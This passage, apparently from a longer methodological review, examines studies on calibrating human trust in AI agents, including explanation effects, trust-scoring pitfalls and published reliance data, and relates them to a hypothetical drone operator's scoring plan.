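Hani, Margondai and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Machine*, used average learning rates of 0.10 and 0.30 in a much larger simulation of people using a driving assistant. They ran 24,000 simulated people through 1,000 decisions each, with an assistant that was right 60%, 70% or 90% of the time. The assistant gave no explanation, its confidence, a brief rationale, or its confidence and a rationale with a statement of uncertainty. The average difference between trust and reliability was 0.454 without an explanation and 0.261 with the fullest one, a reduction of 42.5%. The simulated people followed the assistant in 17.6% of decisions without an explanation and 42.9% with the fullest one.

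These figures follow from the model's assumptions and are not evidence about drivers. A simulated person does not read an explanation, so the programmers have to decide how each kind of explanation changes trust. The paper does not give the equation they used. With 24,000 simulated people, the very high statistical significance adds no such evidence either. The paper also reports the error with the fullest explanation inconsistently, as about 0.10 in describing one graph and as 0.238 at the end of the run in describing another.

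Hani and colleagues say that experiments with people are needed to validate the results and refine the parameters. Fitting this kind of model would require sequences of real people accepting or overriding an agent, learning the outcome and deciding again, with and without explanations. Researchers would then have to test the model on other people, because different combinations of starting trust, learning rates and thresholds can fit the same choices. Until then, a team can use the model to find out which assumptions would change the team's design. For example, if E looks better than R only when people react equally to successes and failures, the team can look for evidence of that reaction in published human data.

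### A score that needs each person's answer

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) measured calibrated trust in an agent among 248 people. An agent built on GPT-3.5 wrote a plan for each of six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill or booking a flight, and then carried it out in a simulation. Participants answered yes or no when asked whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. They scored 1 for trusting a flawless plan or distrusting a flawed one, and 0 otherwise. The researchers scored trust in the execution the same way.

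The average score for plans was 0.50. Someone who trusted every original plan would have scored the same, since three of the six were flawless. The results for individual tasks suggest that most people trusted nearly all the original plans. Group averages ranged from 0.75 to 0.97 on the tasks with flawless original plans, and from 0.03 to 0.27 on the others. Letting some groups edit the plans did not improve their calibration on any task.

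A log can supply half of this score, because an expert can judge a plan without asking the participant anything. The other half is the participant's answer, which the log does not constrain. In the 100 drone decisions, an operator would score 0.69 by trusting everything, 0.31 by trusting nothing, 1 by trusting only the successes, and 0 by trusting only the failures.

The score also treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. An operator who trusted only the 40 decisions stated at 0.9 would correctly trust 30 of them and correctly distrust the 21 failures among the rest, for a score of 0.51. Trusting everything scores much higher, at 0.69, but with a loss of 2 per failure its average gain is lower, at 0.07 per decision compared with 0.10. A team therefore needs to account for losses even when it has human answers.

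### Studies in which people relied on an agent

The ideal-operator calculation works well for one of the older experiments on explanations that a robot generates from its own decision model. In *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team* (2016), Wang, Pynadath and Hill analysed data from 140 people who searched buildings in a simulated town with a robot scout. The robot declared each building safe or dangerous, and the person decided whether to spend time putting on protective gear. One version of the robot was always right. The other had a faulty camera and sometimes missed gunmen, so about one in six of its assessments was wrong. Depending on the condition, the robot gave no explanation, stated its confidence as a percentage, or described what each sensor had detected.

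With a robot that is always right, an ideal operator simply follows it, so an explanation has no value. With the faulty robot, an explanation can help, because its confidence dropped when its sensors disagreed. The human results followed this pattern:

| Correct decisions | No explanation | Confidence | Sensor readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot always right | 93.4% | 87.8% | 93.0% |
| Robot with faulty camera | 71.9% | 91.9% | 87.0% |

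None of the differences in the first row was statistically significant, but in the second row both explanations were clearly better than no explanation. People did not follow the faulty robot significantly more or less often, so they seem to have become better at choosing when to follow it, which a count of acceptances alone would not show.

The experiment also shows why a team needs to know how often people are right without an explanation. Always following the faulty robot would have been right about 83% of the time, so an explanation could have raised an ideal operator's accuracy by at most 17 percentage points. The confidence statements raised participants' accuracy by 20 points because participants had done worse without them than someone who always followed the robot.

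In *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), 280 participants corrected an agent and had to judge whether it had improved. The agent collected coloured balls and avoided lava on a grid. After each of five rounds, the system replaced the agent's policy with one that fitted the corrections better, which sometimes made the agent worse overall. One group was only told that the policy had changed. The others watched the old and new policies side by side on the same board, a random board, or the board where the policies' scores differed most, and then chose which policy to keep.

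When the update was harmful, people who saw the board with the largest difference chose the better policy 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% for those who saw the original board. "Better" here means better on average over 18 boards. Seeing the original board was more useful for judging performance on that board alone. These results support testing offline which episodes to show, since a program can calculate how often the policy that does better on the displayed board is also better overall. The gap on harmful updates is large, but the paper's significance tests overstate the certainty of the results because they treat each choice as independent, although each person made up to five.

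The evidence about reliance is weaker. Each participant decided only once, at the end, whether to play for a bonus themselves or let the agent play. Delegation was highest in the group that saw the largest differences, but its lead was significant only over the group that saw random boards (p = 0.02; the other two comparisons gave p = 0.068 and p = 0.078). Because more delegation is not necessarily better, the quality of the agents people delegated to is more relevant. Only the largest-differences group showed a significant result here, with people who delegated having better agents than people who did not. The study does not show whether this benefit would carry over to an operator who judges the drone turn by turn.

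### Studies in which people only judged an agent

Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, preregistered the analysis for their study of 418 people in the UK. Each person saw 15 skin lesions with an AI's melanoma score, a score for how reliable that prediction was, and an image marking the areas that influenced it. They rated their trust in each prediction, its trustworthiness and its accuracy. Beforehand, four groups had seen either no example predictions, confident ones, unconfident ones or both. A fifth group had seen both and also learned that small distortions such as blurring could greatly change the AI's predictions.

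The researchers measured calibration as the distance between people's ratings and the AI's actual performance. Only the warning about distortions reliably made a difference, and only to the ratings of individual cases. Even for those ratings, trust calibration differed significantly from that of the group without examples for only three of the six performance benchmarks. The choice of benchmark therefore belongs in the team's dated plan for testing E.

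The set of 15 cases people saw accounted for 30.6% of the variation in how well calibrated their trust was, while the introductions added only 3.2%. Ventura and colleagues infer that people noticed differences in the quality of the predictions. But part of this result may follow from how calibration is calculated. If everyone gave a rating of 0.7 regardless of what they saw, people whose cases had an accuracy of 0.7 would be perfectly calibrated, and those whose cases had an accuracy of 0.9 would be off by 0.2, even though nobody had noticed anything. The set of cases accounted for only 6.4% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves, which fits this explanation.

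Calibration did not improve over the 15 cases, which is evidence against assuming that people will learn to correct an explanation's stated confidence just by using the system. But participants never learned the true diagnoses, so they had little to learn from, whereas drone operators usually find out how a flight ended. The study also recorded no decisions to accept or override a prediction, so it cannot show whether anyone relied on the AI more appropriately.

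In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) worked with air traffic controllers, whose role is closer to an operator's. The controllers watched two agents direct simulated aircraft and commented aloud. The display marked which other aircraft had influenced each decision and, for one agent, also showed the planned routes. The controllers used this information to find faults. In one case, an agent had treated an aircraft as a constraint because a faster one might catch up with it, but the controllers considered the 12-knot difference negligible.

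These preliminary findings also suggest that the offline score may define success too narrowly. The controllers could understand an agent and accept that it was safe but still not trust it, because its work did not meet their professional standards. If the invented drone's log counts every undamaged landing as a success, operators who think a good pilot would have finished the leg may override a turn with a stated 0.9 chance of success. The team might call this distrust, although the operators are applying a standard that the score omits. The team could interview a few operators to learn about such standards before setting the values for success and failure. The study can't show how common these judgements are or how they affect reliance, because the controllers observed the agents and did not have to accept or reject their decisions.

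### Why higher rated trust is not better calibration

A higher trust rating is an improvement only if people trusted the agent too little before. For the drone that succeeds 69% of the time, an explanation that raises an operator's estimate of its success rate from 50% to 70% improves calibration, but one that raises the estimate from 70% to 90% worsens calibration.

In the robot experiment, confidence statements raised average trust in the faulty robot's ability from 4.31 to 6.15 on a seven-point scale. The robot that was always right averaged 6.18 when it gave the same kind of statement. As judgements of ability, the ratings were poorly calibrated, because people rated a robot that was wrong one time in six almost as highly as one that was never wrong. Yet people made much better decisions with the faulty robot when it stated its confidence. Wang and colleagues suggest that people trusted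 it more because the statements made it more useful. The ratings alone could not have shown whether the explanation had helped or misled people.

Other results support this. In He and colleagues' study of the planning agent, participants with a greater general tendency to trust automation rated the agent as more trustworthy (correlation 0.70), but their trust in its results was slightly less well calibrated (−0.17). Solomon and colleagues found no significant difference in overall satisfaction between the three kinds of demonstration, although one was far better at exposing harmful updates. In the skin-lesion study, ratings of trust, trustworthiness and accuracy correlated with each other at 0.87 to 0.93, so all three may have reflected one general impression.

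A team that wants to check its offline score against published data should therefore look for studies that recorded whether people accepted or overrode each decision, and that included enough bad decisions. Suppose operators accepted 36 of the 40 drone decisions stated at 0.9 both before and after they had E, but switched from overriding four successes to overriding four failures. With a loss of 2 per failure, that change would add 12 points.
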